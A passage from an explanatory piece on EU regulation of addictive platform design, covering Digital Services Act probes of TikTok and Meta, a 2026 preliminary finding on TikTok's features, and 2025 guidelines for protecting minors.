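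The European Union has focused more on design. The European Commission opened investigations into TikTok and Meta in 2024 under the Digital Services Act, partly over addictive features. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the law. A company can respond to a preliminary finding before any final decision.

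The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors also advise platforms to switch off features such as autoplay by default, and to give more weight to what children explicitly say they want than to what they watch. Unlike New York's rule, this weighting would keep personalisation but change the evidence it is based on. It would help a twelve-year-old who asks for fewer videos about dieting but keeps watching them, though it would do less for one who asks for more.
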